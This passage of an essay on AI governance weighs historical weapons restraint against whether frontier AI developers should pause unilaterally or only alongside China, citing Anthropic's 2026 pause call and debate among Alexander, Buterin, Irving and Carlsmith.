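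### Weapons that nobody built

People who think restraint is possible can point to a long list of abandoned technologies. Between 31 and 38 countries seriously considered or worked on nuclear weapons, and most of them never built one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed 10,000-megaton bomb never got past the design stage.

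Weapons that states chose not to build are easy to overlook because they leave less trace than the ones they built. Some were impractical and others were cut in budget fights, but in a few cases officials seem to have worried about the danger or about their country's reputation. Those motives are easy to miss in hindsight, when any abandoned weapon can look impractical. These cases are good evidence that states don't build every weapon they can.

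The list is less encouraging for AI in particular. Many of these projects needed years of spending before they could produce anything useful, and a single institution often controlled them. AI developers can sell each new model along the way, and several companies are competing to build the next one.

Lamberth and Scharre offer a better guide to which limits might work. They ask how useful a weapon is compared with how horrifying people find it, whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on one another, and how many must agree. A formal treaty seems to matter little. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare" after finding that a breach by one side almost always led the other to respond in kind.

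Morrow studied countries already at war, when restraint is hardest, and several of the promises in the military record lasted for decades in peacetime. Still, his finding fits the numerical example, in which a rival's likely response protects a promise better than a fixed penalty does. By Lamberth and Scharre's standards, restraint is easier for frontier AI because few developers can build it. But the technology's usefulness and the difficulty of verifying compliance make restraint harder.

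### Whether one side should stop first

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a global pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that the company compared the idea to nuclear arms control. On 6 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable.

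The best case against a developer stopping alone starts from the collective-action problem that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its scaling policy. If the most careful developers stay ahead instead of stopping, they can use their lead for safety work when it matters most.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this in a post against what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). According to his reply in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to get as far ahead as they can, work on making their AI safe, and release it at the last possible moment.

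Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalist race for dominance, because in both, people who believe they are the good side build the dangerous thing first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. These replies rightly point out that every competitor can think of itself as the careful one, but they don't show that stopping would make the others stop.

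Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, addresses that problem in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). In his version, one company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, defines the pause in its own terms and moves its staff to safety research and products. It resumes training if other developers do not follow, so it risks a limited delay for a chance to start a wider halt. Irving also disputes that a promise to stop if others stop is easier to get. He argues that such a promise requires a company to act on uncertain evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies are not used to doing.

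Whether anyone would follow depends on what the rivals want. Carlsmith doubts that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does. In his illustration, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If your rival rushes, you would rather build it first. But if your rival waits, rushing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50, so you would probably rather wait too.

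Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, so a convincing first move can help, and assuming that the other side won't cooperate can lead it not to. Carlsmith admits that this logic fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does. People who disagree about pausing first therefore disagree partly about what Chinese leaders and rival companies believe.

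Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in 1985 closely resembled Irving's plan, and it failed because the United States did not join. His second halt, in 1991, went better because Congress could force a reluctant president to match it. A pause by an American AI company might find similar support at home. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. China has no independent legislature that could force its leaders to follow, so they would have to want a pause themselves.
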